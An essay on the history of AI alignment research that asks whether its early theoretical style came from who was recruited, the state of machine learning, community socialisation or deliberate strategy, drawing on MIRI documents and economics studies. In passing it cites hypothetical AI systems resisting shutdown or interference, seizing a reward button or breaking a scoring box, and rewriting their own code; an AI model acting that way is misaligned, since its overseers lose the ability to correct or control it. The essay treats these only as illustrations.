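# Why early AI alignment research was theoretical: who was recruited, or when they worked

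## Alignment research before 2017 and three explanations of its theoretical character

AI alignment research is work on making advanced AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, call a system aligned if what it does fits the values of some given party, which could be one person, an organisation or all of humanity. Alignment is difficult because a machine can reach a stated goal in a way nobody wanted. In a well-known example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligent machine given the job of making as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory and tries to stop anyone from interfering.

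Most people who work on AI alignment today run experiments, many of them on language models. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that there are about 600 full-time researchers in technical AI safety, most of them working on empirical topics. Before 2017, researchers typically produced proofs, formal models or conceptual arguments, and experiments on running systems were secondary or absent. This report calls that way of working "theory-first". There are at least three possible explanations for it, all of which concern a very small group of people.

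### Who did the work

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They aimed to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. By MIRI's own account, Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012 it put most of its effort into building communities. One was the rationalist community, the people and organisations that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, the forum LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality. MIRI made research its main focus only in 2013, with a mathematical programme on idealised agents called agent foundations.

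Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the seed grant could fund a few people for three years. FHI worked mostly on large questions about humanity's prospects, but also did some technical research. It closed in April 2024.

For most of this period, only a few organisations worked on AI safety. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), which has the most detailed figures, reports that FHI and MIRI did almost all the work in 2014 and spent $1.75 million between them. Funding grew after January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a Boston organisation, held a conference in Puerto Rico. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy recounts that Elon Musk then announced a $10 million donation for research on keeping AI beneficial. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants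 Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reported that 37 research teams would share about $7 million. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had an explicit AI safety programme, and total spending had reached perhaps $6.6 million.

The field was still tiny. At the end of 2016 MIRI had seven research fellows, which made it the largest technical group in the world. Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had joined in the last weeks of the year, and AI Impacts put OpenAI and Google Brain at between 0.5 and 1.5 full-time posts. These are guesses based on conversations and hiring gossip. Later estimates of the whole field in 2016 are larger but no more reliable. As one reader pointed out, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* puts the number of technical researchers that year above 100, while the same author's 2022 version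 put it below 50. On any of these numbers, the preferences of a dozen people could set the character of the field, so an explanation of that character doesn't have to apply to researchers in general.

### What theory-first work looked like

*Logical Induction*, published in September 2016 by five MIRI researchers (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), probably contains the best-known technical result of the period. It deals with uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows. For example, someone who has not calculated the 87,653rd digit of π should give the claim that it is a 7, which we can call φ, a probability of about 10%. Standard probability theory forbids this because it does not allow for a reasoner who has not yet worked out the consequences of what they know. If A implies B, the probability of A cannot exceed the probability of B. If φ is true, it follows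 from arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, and a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2.

"Logical Induction" uses an imaginary stock market to define sensible probabilities for mathematical sentences. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's probability for the sentence on day *n* is the share's price that day. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a finite amount and using a strategy that a computer can run in polynomial time (roughly, efficiently). For example, suppose the reasoner kept pricing claims of the form "this hard-to-compute digit is a 7" at 90 cents. A trader who sold every such share would pay out a dollar one time in ten, gaining 80 cents a share on average, and the profits would grow without limit. The criterion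 rules this out, so the price must settle near 10 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable algorithm meets the criterion. They also proved that many properties follow from the criterion, including that the reasoner learns to hold accurate beliefs about its own beliefs. Nothing in the paper depends on running the algorithm, which they call "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The connection to alignment is indirect. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the result, illustrates the connection with a chess player who blunders. A machine trying to learn what the player wants should not conclude that the player wanted to lose, and to avoid that conclusion it needs a model of people who cannot work out every consequence of what they know.

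Nine months later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017) trained programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots, using only people's judgements about which of two short clips of behaviour was better. Readers can check *Logical Induction* by following its proofs, whereas the worth of the Atari result depended on how the programs performed when run, and they might have failed.

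### The field beside machine learning

Alignment became a research field during the years of deep learning, the method of training large many-layered neural networks on data. The table shows the two side by side. The machine-learning entries are milestones that Burden et al. single out, and two of the 2016 alignment entries come from the wiki *Timeline of AI safety*.

| Year | Alignment research | Machine learning |
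|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the future MIRI | |
| 2005 | Bostrom founds FHI | |
| 2012 | | A deep network makes a leap in image recognition |
| 2013 | MIRI turns to agent foundations | DeepMind publishes its first paper on a network that learns Atari games |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes the book *Superintelligence* | |
| 2015 | Puerto Rico conference; grants to 37 teams | DeepMind reports human-level play in most of the Atari games it tried |
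| 2016 | *Logical Induction*; the agenda paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"; the Center for Human-Compatible AI opens | DeepMind's AlphaGo beats the Go champion Lee Sedol |
| 2017 | Learning from human preferences on Atari; MIRI begins engineering-heavy work | |

MIRI started its mathematical programme in 2013, a year after the image-recognition result and in the same year as the first Atari paper. Learning systems improved quickly while the programme ran, though nobody could know at the start how much they would improve.

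Burden et al. divide the history into three eras. They describe the first, up to the turn of the millennium, as speculative, with ideas such as the mathematician I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion" and Vernor Vinge's singularity. In the 2000s, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others began to reason about AI using decision theory and Bayesian probability. A typical result is that a machine with a shutdown button will resist shutdown if it is given too little utility for being shut down, but has a reason to make its overseers press the button if it is given too much. The modern era begins shortly after *Superintelligence* was published in 2014 and is marked by a growing amount of empirical work, in contrast to what Burden et al. call "the largely theoretical work pre-2014".

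Burden et al. also attribute the change to deep learning, which they say spurred experiments by showing researchers what advanced AI might actually look like. That is a plausible reading of the order of events, but their chapter is a narrative history and does not try to rule out others. They also credit *Superintelligence* with drawing in talent and money, so the new people and the new systems arrived together. They add that the turn to idealised rational agents in the 2000s mirrored a trend in AI research at large. If so, some of the early field's theoretical style reflected the style of AI research generally.

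### What counts as alignment research

How theoretical the early field looks depends a good deal on which work is counted. Christiano and colleagues, who ran the 2017 Atari experiment, cite experiments from 2009 onwards in which programs learned from human feedback, and say that their own algorithm follows the same basic approach as work by Akrour and others from 2012 and 2014. Those earlier researchers were training working systems to do what people wanted during the supposedly theoretical period, but a count that starts from MIRI and FHI leaves them out.

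Robustness, the study of whether a system keeps behaving well in unfamiliar or hostile conditions, raises the same difficulty. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists it among the objectives of alignment. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* defines AI safety more broadly still, as research on any "unintended behavior in AI systems". AI Impacts, by contrast, counted only organisations working explicitly to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, which excluded mainstream work on verification, control and transparency. Under that rule, the field of 2014 consisted of two institutes, one of philosophers and one of mathematicians, so it was theoretical almost by definition.

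How safety is defined still affects the results of recent studies. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 conference papers, put the robustness of narrow systems in a separate class from safety, and called the definitions the study's main design decision. Agent foundations made up 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 and 0.6% in 2025. The 2020 figure represents only about six papers, because safety papers were about 0.5% of the 6,946 accepted that year. It would have been smaller if the study had counted robustness as safety.

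The date at which the field took off varies with the search terms. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of 172 papers, found that publication began in earnest around 2015. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) dates the growth from 2016. The text analysis in *Researching Alignment Research* (2022) found fewer than twenty articles a year until 2017, when the number began to rise rapidly.

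The narrow definition is still the right one for asking why early alignment research was theoretical, because the question is about people who gave advanced AI as their reason for working. Roboticists' experiments need no special explanation, but they are still relevant because they show how people with different training approached a neighbouring problem in the same years. Even under the narrow definition, the fact that people at MIRI did mathematics does not show that mathematics was the only work to be done.

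The 2017 boundary is also approximate. It is convenient because the Atari paper appeared that June, MIRI moved its main effort to engineering-heavy research that year, and the literature began to grow by at least one count. But the people working in the field had started to change earlier. In *The AI Safety Landscape*, written in December 2016, the blogger Peter (2016) recalled Yudkowsky complaining two and a half years earlier, with some justice, that virtually nobody outside MIRI worked on existential risk from AI. By 2016, Peter found one of MIRI's talks a bit hard to tell apart from a safety talk by someone with mainstream affiliations. Papers also lag behind funding. AI Impacts assumed that the teams who won grants in 2015 spent none of the money that year, 37% in 2016, and the rest from 2017 on. Some of the apparent change in 2017 is therefore delayed output from people who joined the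 field in 2015 and 2016, and theoretical work continued after they arrived.

### Three explanations

The selection explanation attributes the theoretical character of early alignment research to the people who entered the field. It holds that they came mainly through the rationalist community, rather than through machine learning doctorates or academic grants. On this view, LessWrong attracted people who already enjoyed abstract argument, MIRI hired from among them, and they would have written proofs whatever machines were available.

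The era explanation is that early alignment research was theoretical because of the machines available at the time. A learning system is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data or reward rather than from rules written by hand. The strong version is that before 2017 no learning system was worth experimenting on. The weak version is that researchers could have run experiments but would have learned little about advanced AI from them, because a program that balances a simulated pole has too little in common with a machine that can outwit its overseers. On either version, an experimentalist who joined the field in 2010 would have ended up doing theory too.

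According to the socialisation explanation, people acquired their taste for theory after they joined. Newcomers may have arrived with no settled taste, or with a taste for programming, and learned from those around them which problems were deep and which were a distraction. The community framed its open problems in terms of logic and decision theory, and it admired people who made progress on them and gave them its few jobs. If the same newcomers had gone to a machine-learning laboratory at the same age, they would have learned to run experiments.

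## What each explanation predicts and why they are hard to separate

All three explanations predict that early alignment research would be mostly theoretical, as it was, so this fact does not favour one over the others. They make different predictions about what would have happened in other circumstances. Suppose ten roboticists had taken up the problem in 2008. If the selection explanation is right, they would have gone on building and testing machines. If the era explanation is right, they would soon have found that they learned little about advanced AI from their robots, and would have turned to theory. If the socialisation explanation is right, they would have been writing proofs within a few years if they had joined the rationalist community, but not if they had stayed in a robotics laboratory.

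Nobody can run that experiment, so the best alternative is to compare researchers who differed in how or when they entered the field, or in how long they had been there.

### Entry route and period

Imagine sorting every alignment researcher by entry route and period, and working out what share of each group mainly did theory. The result might look like this (all the figures are invented):

| Entry route | Before 2017 | After 2017 |
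|---|---|---|
| Rationalist | 90% | 40% |
| Other | 60% | 10% |

Here the effects of route and period add together. Coming through the rationalist community raises the share doing theory by 30 percentage points in both periods, and the change of period lowers it by 50 points for both routes. The two rows would be identical if only the era mattered, and the two columns would be identical if only the route mattered. In the second case, the field as a whole could still have become less theoretical because the mix of people changed.

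Suppose 80% of researchers came by the rationalist route before 2017 and 20% afterwards. With the figures above, the share of the whole field doing theory falls from 84% to 16%. The change of period accounts for 50 points of that 68-point fall, and the change in the mix of people accounts for the other 18.

The causes need not add up so neatly. Here is a second invented case:

| Entry route | Before 2017 | After 2017 |
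|---|---|---|
| Rationalist | 95% | 60% |
| Other | 90% | 10% |

The routes differ by only five points before 2017 and by fifty afterwards. This could have happened even if the rationalist group's preferences never changed. Nearly everyone did theory in the early period because there was little else to do, so preferences showed only once people had a choice. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the early figures alone that selection had no effect.

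The rationalist community could therefore still have recruited people inclined to theory even if the early gap between routes was small, but a small gap limits how much that inclination explains. With these figures, the field before 2017 would have been almost as theoretical if outsiders had replaced every rationalist, because the era alone was enough to make it so. The inclination alone was nearly enough too, since most of the rationalist group still do theory when they could be running experiments.

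When causes overlap like this, how much of the effect is due to selection depends on which cause changes first. If the mix of people again goes from 80% rationalist to 20%, and the machines change too, the share of the field doing theory now falls from 94% to 20%. The new people account for 3 points of that fall if they arrive before the machines change, and 30 points if they arrive after.

The real field also had too few people for small differences to be informative. In a group of ten outsiders, one person changing jobs moves the share by ten percentage points, which is twice the early gap in the second case.

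Neither case lets us separate selection from socialisation. Someone who came through LessWrong arrived with certain tastes and then spent years among people who shared them, so both explanations predict a higher figure in the rationalist row. We would need to know how long each person had been in that community to tell the two apart.

### Entry year, calendar year and time in the field

If the community taught people to prefer theory, they should have become more theoretical the longer they stayed. That sounds easy to check, but time in the field is tied to two other quantities:

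calendar year = entry year + years since entry

A researcher who joined in 2010 and was still working in 2016 had been in the field for six years. Changing one of these numbers changes at least one of the others, so their effects are hard to separate. Sociologists have the same difficulty with age, birth year and calendar year when they study how attitudes or diseases change. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, found little agreement on how to handle it, despite hundreds of articles and dozens of books.

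A little algebra shows what goes wrong. Let *P* be the calendar year, *C* the entry year and *T* the years since entry, and suppose that the share of people doing theory changes steadily with each of them. Leaving out a constant,

theory share = *aP* + *bC* + *cT*

The number *a* is the effect of the era, *b* is the difference between people who entered in successive years, and *c* is the effect of each further year in the community. Roughly, these correspond to the era, selection and socialisation explanations. But *T* = *P* − *C*, so

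*aP* + *bC* + *c*(*P* − *C*) = (*a* + *c*)*P* + (*b* − *c*)*C*

However many researchers one studies, the data yield only two numbers, *a* + *c* and *b* − *c*, and there are three unknowns.

Suppose that among people who entered in any given year, the share doing theory falls by 6 points a year, so *a* + *c* = −6. Suppose also that in any given calendar year, people who entered one year later are 2 points less likely to do theory, so *b* − *c* = −2. All of these accounts fit:

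| Era (*a*) | Entrants (*b*) | Time in the community (*c*) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | −2 | 0 | Better machines drew everyone away from theory, later entrants liked it less, and the community taught nobody anything |
| −8 | 0 | +2 | Entrants were alike throughout; the community pushed them towards theory, and better machines pulled harder the other way |
| −4 | −4 | −2 | Better machines mattered less, later entrants liked theory much less, and members tired of it as time went on |

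These accounts predict the same share for every group in every year, so more data of the same kind cannot distinguish between them. According to Fosse and Winship, by far the most common response is to leave out at least one of the three quantities, which amounts to assuming that it has no effect. Anyone who credits deep learning with the turn to experiments without asking who was joining the field makes this assumption. More elaborate statistical methods often rely on a similar assumption that is harder to see. Fosse and Winship show that one popular multilevel model tends to show no overall trend between birth cohorts because of how it is built.

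A sudden change can partly separate the explanations, because the algebra only makes steady trends indistinguishable. If researchers from every entry year took up experiments within the same eighteen months, steady trends could not explain it, and the cause would have to be something that happened in those months. That cause might be new money or new employers rather than better machines, since the effect of a calendar year includes everything that happened in it.

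Another option is to rule out implausible values by assuming that time in the community never made people less theoretical and that later entrants were never keener on theory than earlier ones. In the example, *c* must then lie between 0 and 2, which puts *a* between −8 and −6, so the era would be the largest influence anywhere in that range. Both assumptions are disputable, but at least they are explicit. Fosse and Winship also recommend measuring the underlying causes directly. Here that would mean finding out what people liked doing before they joined, what the machines of the time could do, and what work the community praised.

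### Comparisons that help

Comparing people who came to the field by different routes but worked in the same year holds the era fixed. If LessWrong readers were writing proofs in 2012 while people with machine-learning doctorates ran experiments on the same problem, the state of the technology cannot fully explain why the LessWrong readers chose theory. It could still be part of the reason, since a doctoral student had code, computers and a supervisor who knew how to use them. Such experiments would refute the strong era claim, that there was nothing to experiment on, but they would refute the weak one only if they had also taught people something about advanced AI.

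A gap between routes might reflect what people brought with them or what they learned afterwards. The best time to look is in their first weeks, before they have learned much from others. If the gap already exists then, selection is the likelier cause.

One can also compare newcomers with long-standing members in the same year. Socialisation predicts that the long-standing members will be more theoretical, but so does a change in the kind of person who joins. In the algebra, this comparison gives *c* − *b*, which mixes the two effects. The comparison can also mislead if newcomers who dislike theory leave after a year, because those who remain will look as if the community had converted them, even though nobody changed their mind.

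Comparing people who arrived by the same route in different years holds the route fixed while the machines change. If LessWrong recruits wrote proofs in 2010 and trained models in 2020, the route alone cannot have caused the difference. But a forum can attract different readers as it grows, and once experiments are possible it may attract people who would not have been interested before. For newcomers, this comparison gives *a* + *b*.

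Comparing one person's work across the years is probably most revealing, because the tastes that person arrived with stay constant. That leaves *a* + *c*, the era and the time spent in the community, which should have opposite effects. Another year among theorists should make someone more theoretical, while better machines should make experiments more attractive. If someone who has done theory for ten years takes up experiments soon after capable systems appear, that is good evidence for the era explanation. The evidence is weaker if the community began praising experiments at the same time, because socialisation would then also predict the switch. A theorist who keeps working on proofs is harder to interpret, because by then an original taste for theory would look the same as a learned one.

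### When one cause produces another

So far the era, the recruits and the teaching have figured as separate causes. They may not have been.

In 2005 there was no impressive learning system to worry about, so the case for working on advanced AI rested on argument. It attracted people who could be moved by an abstract argument, and such people may well enjoy abstract work. It didn't attract people who need to see something go wrong before they will work on it. Anyone who surveyed those who joined would find strong theoretical tastes and might credit the selection explanation, even though the state of AI at the time had determined who joined. Comparing only people with the same tastes would not fix this, and would hide part of the era's effect, because the era influenced the research partly by determining whose tastes were represented.

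Hiring can mislead in a similar way. An organisation that has already decided on a mathematical programme will look for mathematicians. A few years later its staff will be far more theoretical than the people it turned down, because the programme determined who was hired. Selection would then explain why the work continued in the same style, but not why the organisation chose that style originally. The dates and wording of hiring criteria therefore matter as much as the tastes of the people hired.

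Statisticians who study friendship are familiar with this problem. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) discusses two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because both have recently been injured, and whose weight then changes because of their injuries. An observer who didn't know about the injuries might think that one friend had influenced the other. Friends may also change together because they share surroundings. Similarity before meeting corresponds closely to selection, shared surroundings to era, and influence to socialisation.

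*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows that researchers generally cannot separate the effects of similarity, influence and personal traits without strong assumptions or very good information about the people involved. It also shows that simple imitation can produce a substantial correlation between people's lasting traits and their choices, even when the trait has no natural connection to the choice. A correlation between mathematical training and theoretical alignment work would therefore be weaker evidence for selection than it looks, because mathematicians who mostly knew other mathematicians might just have copied one another.

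### How economists tackled the same problem

In most studies, economics students behave more selfishly than other students. Researchers have long argued over whether selfish people choose economics (selection) or economics makes people selfish (indoctrination). *Selection or indoctrination* (Bauman and Rose, 2011) had unusually good data for deciding between the two.

Each quarter, the University of Washington asked students registering online for classes whether they wanted to give $3 to WashPIRG, a left-leaning activist group, and $3 to Affordable Tuition Now, which lobbied on tuition fees and financial aid. Bauman and Rose had anonymous records for 8,743 students from 1999 to 2002, with their majors, the dates of any economics classes and their donations each quarter. *The Dismal Education* (Bauman 2011), a newspaper article about the study, reported that about 5% of economics majors gave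 to WashPIRG in a given quarter, against 8% of other arts and sciences majors. The figures for the tuition group were 10% and almost 15%.

Because the records covered several years, Bauman and Rose could relate each student's giving to the economics classes that student had taken so far. Among economics majors, the classes made no significant difference. According to *The Moral Effects of Economic Teaching* (Etzioni, 2015), senior majors were as unlikely to give as younger majors who had taken far fewer classes. This points to selection, but students in other subjects gave less after taking an economics class, which points to indoctrination.

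Teaching changed people who had not chosen the subject but had no visible effect on those who had. Something similar could have happened in alignment research. A mathematician who sought out MIRI may already have liked theory and changed little, while a programmer who ended up in the community through friends may have changed a good deal. Finding no socialisation among people who sought out the field would therefore not rule it out among those who had not.

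Bauman also pointed out that economics majors might have "lost their innocence" in high school, since other research suggests that studying economics before university reduces giving. What looks like selection at university entry could then be the effect of earlier teaching. The same doubt applies to anyone who read LessWrong for five years before taking a research job. A taste for theory looks like something the person brought along if we count from the first day of the job, but the community may have taught it to them during those years of reading.

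A student might also refuse to fund WashPIRG out of dislike for its politics. Bauman, replying to critics under the blog post *Alas, Poor Yoram* (2011), cited a similar choice at the University of Zurich, where the money went to needy and foreign students and economists again gave less than the rest. That makes politics a less likely explanation, but it does not show what caused the difference.

The Zurich research also shows why a study that follows individuals needs a comparison group. Frey and Meier (2003) tracked the same students over time and found that economics students became somewhat less willing to contribute during their studies. Willingness fell more among medical and veterinary students, so blaming economics for the decline would have been a mistake. Frey and Meier attributed the greater selfishness of business students to selection.

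Later results are mixed. *Does economics make you selfish?* (Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues, 2021) was designed to separate the effects of teaching and selection, and found no discernible effect of four intermediate microeconomics courses on self-interest. *Do Fields of Study Shape Social Preferences?* (Petersen, Sonnabend and Weibler, 2025) found both effects. In an experiment run in Berlin in 2010, 218 students of business or social work divided small sums of money between themselves and a stranger. Business students in their first week already kept more than social work students did, and business students near the end of their degrees kept even more. Petersen and colleagues concluded that selection and teaching contributed about equally to the most selfish choices.

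But their final-term students were different people from their first-term students and had enrolled years earlier. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of teaching with any difference between intakes, just as *c* − *b* does. Another problem is that the social work students gave away nearly half the money in their first week and about as much at the end, so Petersen and colleagues could not tell whether the training had no effect or the students already gave too much for an effect to show. The second invented case, where almost everyone did theory before 2017, has the same problem.

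Selection may also explain people's preferences while teaching explains their beliefs. In a classroom survey of more than 500 students, Espín and co-authors found that economics students reported being more self-interested than their peers from their first year, but only the senior economics students were more likely than their peers to think that higher unemployment benefits would make people unwilling to work. The students seem to have brought their preferences with them and learned their beliefs about other people. An alignment researcher could likewise have arrived already liking proofs and learned only later to believe that experiments on existing machines were a waste of time.

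## The reasons researchers gave at the time

MIRI's staff published their reasons for working on theory, which they thought was the most useful thing a small group could do before anyone had built a smarter-than-human machine. This suggests a fourth explanation, that early alignment research was theoretical because researchers deliberately chose theory as a strategy. On this view, the same people would have run experiments, whether or not they enjoyed them, if they had expected experiments to help more.

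People's writing is better evidence of what they believed than of why they believed it, since anyone who loves proofs can find a good argument for writing them. But MIRI's arguments are specific enough to show what its researchers thought of the machines of the time, which bears directly on whether their work was theoretical because of when they did it.

### A machine that makes diamond

*MIRI's Approach*, an essay Nate Soares wrote for MIRI in July 2015, gives the fullest statement of these reasons. The institute had three people on its research team at the time. Soares looked for research problems by asking what people would "still be unable to solve, even if the challenge were far simpler", for example if they had vast computing power and only wanted the machine to do something very simple. Anything they still could not do would point to a gap in their understanding rather than a lack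 of computing power.

Soares kept only the problems that passed three filters. A problem had to be tractable, meaning that researchers could do productive mathematical work on it at the time. It had to be uncrowded, meaning that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve it anyway. And it had to be critical, meaning that people could not safely leave it to a machine without solving it themselves first. Soares thought few readers would dispute the filters and expected them to object to the question instead. But the tractability filter pushed the programme strongly towards theory, because it would exclude any problem that people could study only by training a program and watching what it did, however easy the experiment was.

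His main example is the problem of choosing a program for a hypothetical computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and some robotic factories, that would make it fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Diamond here means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and the machine may take anything apart to get the carbon.

Soares compared this with a task that brute force could handle. A box shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. A large enough computer could become very good at answering by this method:

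1. List every program up to some length, and treat each one as a hypothesis about how the box works.
2. Discard the programs whose output does not match what the box has done so far.
3. Weight the remaining programs so that simpler ones count for more. In the standard version, a program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so a program ten bits shorter than its rival counts about a thousand times as much.
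4. For each possible course of action, average the scores that the remaining programs predict, using these weights.
5. Take the action with the highest average.

No real computer could do this, but it means the problem has a solution in principle. The box does have to be indestructible, or the best-scoring plan will probably be to break it open and make it give the top score every time.

The method fails for diamond because the computer receives no score for how much diamond there is. It would have to look inside each hypothesis and count the carbon atoms. But the hypotheses are programs that reproduce what the computer's sensors detect, and nothing in them is labelled "carbon". Even if a programmer found the atoms and labelled them, the labels might stop working once the computer replaced its theory of atoms with one of protons, neutrons and electrons. A supervisor could provide a score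 by pressing a reward button whenever the machine seemed to be making diamond. The machine's goal would then be button presses, and a clever enough machine might take control of the button.

Soares used this contrast to divide the open problems in AI into two kinds. For vision, researchers already knew a solution in principle and needed one that would run on a real computer. Soares put most AI research in this category, including deep learning, which he called very powerful and exciting. For the diamond machine, nobody knew what program to write even with unlimited computing power, and MIRI chose to work on problems like that.

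Researchers used an old argument about chess to show why solutions in principle matter. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, was a hoax with a person hidden inside, but one of his reasons was wrong. He thought no machine could play chess, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move does. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer could in principle play perfectly, by following every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game, marking each ending as a win, loss or draw, and working backwards on the assumption that both players always choose their best move.

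There are far too many sequences of moves for any computer to do this, and even Deep Blue, which beat the world champion almost half a century later, had to take shortcuts. But Soares argued that someone who knew only what Poe knew would not have been ready to write a practical chess program. The ideal algorithm supplies the necessary concepts, even though nobody needs to run it. MIRI could regard *Logical Induction* as progress for the same reason, although its algorithm is far too slow to use.

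The analogy makes MIRI's approach look more promising than it should, because Shannon knew the complete rules of chess and exactly what counted as winning, while nobody has a comparable definition of a good outcome from advanced AI. Soares also cited Alan Turing and Alonzo Church on computation and Andrey Kolmogorov on probability, as people who laid foundations before anyone could put them to practical use. These are all successes, and estimating MIRI's chances would also require counting the attempts at foundations that failed.

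### Why testing would not be enough

Soares had already made much of this case in MIRI's first technical agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). MIRI announced the agenda on 23 December 2014 in *Our new technical research agenda overview*. It described six research topics, including decision theory, logical uncertainty and machines that tolerate their programmers' mistakes. Soares and Fallenstein later retitled it *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*.

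Soares and Fallenstein wanted to understand formally why a superintelligent machine would behave well. This would require knowing exactly what problem the machine should solve and why that particular machine would solve it. They thought that work on defining the problem could start at once, but that explaining why a particular machine would solve it had to wait until somebody had a practical smarter-than-human system.

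One of their problems shows how little they could hope to learn from experiments. A program plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, and each player can cooperate or betray the other. A player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Since the copy always makes the same move, the program should cooperate. But a program that uses standard causal reasoning will betray, because its choice cannot physically affect what the copy does. In 2014, anyone with a laptop could have programmed two such players and watched them betray each other. That would have confirmed the difficulty, but it would not have shown how a program should work out what would happen if it took an action that it will not take.

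Other topics on the agenda were closer to existing machines. Soares and Fallenstein discussed learning human values from labelled examples, and worried that a machine trained on pictures of happy people might fill the world with smiling puppets. They wanted systems that detect when the training data leaves a question open and ask a person about it. Researchers could have tried versions of this on the learning systems of 2014.

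Soares and Fallenstein thought testing had some use, but that good behaviour in tests would not guarantee good behaviour afterwards, because a superintelligent machine might find plans its programmers had never imagined. Yudkowsky had explained the worry more precisely in October 2013, at a meeting about MIRI's strategy with its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, and three outsiders. In the published transcript (MIRI, 2014), he imagined drawing from a barrel in which every draw has the same chance of failure. After 1,000 successful draws, he would happily trust the next one to have less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing. (A standard rule puts the chance of failure after *n* successes at 1/(*n* + 2), or 1 in 1,002 here.) But the calculation only works if the next draw comes from the same barrel, and a machine that becomes superintelligent can do things it could never do in testing and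 may be able to rewrite its own code.

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science student at Stanford, disagreed. He argued that statistical methods can be very robust without strong assumptions, and that logical methods were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. According to the summary of disagreements that MIRI (2014) published with the transcript, Yudkowsky wanted lawful probabilistic reasoning and a transparent statement of the machine's goals, and did not want to rely on its past good behavior. They were discussing the same machines, but disagreed about how much one could infer about future machines from a good record on existing ones.

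### Theory as a strategy

Some of MIRI's choices followed from a view about where its effort would make the most difference, which supports deliberate strategy as the explanation. Soares and Fallenstein called program verification, the use of proofs to check software, absolutely crucial for reliable programs, but left it out because plenty of people were already working on it. A group that simply liked mathematics would have had no reason to leave it out.

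Choosing uncrowded problems does not by itself favour theory, though. According to AI Impacts' figures, MIRI and FHI did almost all the work on AI safety in 2014, so experiments aimed at the safety of advanced AI were about as uncrowded as theoretical work. To prefer theory, MIRI also had to believe that it would learn less from such experiments.

Fear of helping others build more powerful AI may also have kept MIRI from experimenting with learning systems, but Soares and Fallenstein's agenda offers only weak support for this. They worried that people might learn enough to set off an intelligence explosion before understanding how to make the result reliable, so they restricted the agenda to work that would help with aligned systems in particular. They admitted that progress on their topics could also make intelligent systems in general easier to design, but claimed it would help alignment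 much more. When they explained their choice of topics, they did not give the danger of speeding up AI as a reason against experiments.

Muehlhauser told the October 2013 meeting that he had switched from favouring strategy research to technical research at the start of that year, partly because nobody else would make technical progress. He also expected technical work to attract more intelligent people ("higher-g thinkers") and to get more traction with academics. Meanwhile, groups such as FHI and the Center for Applied Rationality had taken over much of MIRI's work on strategy and community-building. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job.

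Muehlhauser was comparing technical research with strategy research, and most of his reasons would have applied equally well to a programme of experiments. They explain why MIRI turned to technical work in 2013, but not why it chose the kind of technical work it did.

Yudkowsky's reasons explain that choice better. He told the same meeting that he had never had much hope that handing a set of results to an AI project thirty years later would make its machine safe. He thought the builders would have to design for safety from the ground up. If so, experiments on systems that other people had designed for other purposes would be a poor use of time, even if they were easy to run.

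### Should they have waited?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought MIRI was working too early. In a phone call in May 2011, he compared its work to designing Facebook before anyone used the internet (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011, edited transcript). Jaan Tallinn, who supported MIRI, replied that he put the chance of dying in an AI disaster in double digits. He said he felt like someone with a terminal illness, who would look for a cure even if the timing wasn't ideal.

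Karnofsky also suggested that MIRI test its ideas by producing something commercially useful along the way, such as speech recognition or translation software. Tallinn thought this was like demanding that the cure for a fatal disease also have some other use. Dario Amodei, who took part in the call and later attended the 2013 meeting, thought companies such as Google or Facebook might learn things about intelligent systems that changed how everyone understood them, in which case MIRI's concepts might not apply at all.

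A year later, Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made the lack of experiments one of his main complaints. He estimated that if MIRI switched on its machine, the chance of disaster would be above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked a formal argument for its safety. He reasoned that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can try them out and correct them, and that MIRI would be risking the world on a theory "with no experimentation to test the theory first". He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where experts have often proved a scheme secure and then found a mistake in the proof or in their definition of security.

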